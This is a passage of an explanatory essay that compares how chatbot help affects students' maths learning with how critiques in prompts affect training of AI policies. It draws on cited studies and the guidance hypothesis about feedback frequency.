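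The chatbots were early by 2026 standards. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but that alone might not help, because students can copy correct answers just as easily.

Help can improve learning even when a machine writes it, so machine authorship was not the problem. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise maths with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although gains in the two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other. These learners had prepared hints rather than a chatbot that would solve whatever they typed in.

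The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues proposed in 1984 in research on physical skills, holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but leaves people less able to perform without it. If so, less frequent feedback should look better on a test a day later than on one right after practice. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* combined experiments that used either kind of test and did not detect this difference. The harm from GPT Base may therefore come more from receiving answers than from receiving frequent feedback.

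Policies can also learn to use help well without getting better at answering unaided. The policy that Song and colleagues trained with critiques in its prompt was usually no better at first attempts than one trained on scores alone. Cook and colleagues' Gemma model outperformed its comparison copy only after both had received hints. Kim and colleagues address this problem by pairing each successful revision with the original answer, so that the policy learns to prefer the revision without seeing the critique.

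The students with GPT Base did worse than those without it, whereas the policy with critiques mostly failed to gain. One reason may be that Song and colleagues' policy still had to attempt every problem first and learned from the score on that attempt. A student who asks the chatbot straight away skips that attempt, so the help replaces practice the textbook group had to do. Adding a fourth group to Bastani and colleagues' trial could test this, if that group's chatbot answered only after the student had submitted her own solution.
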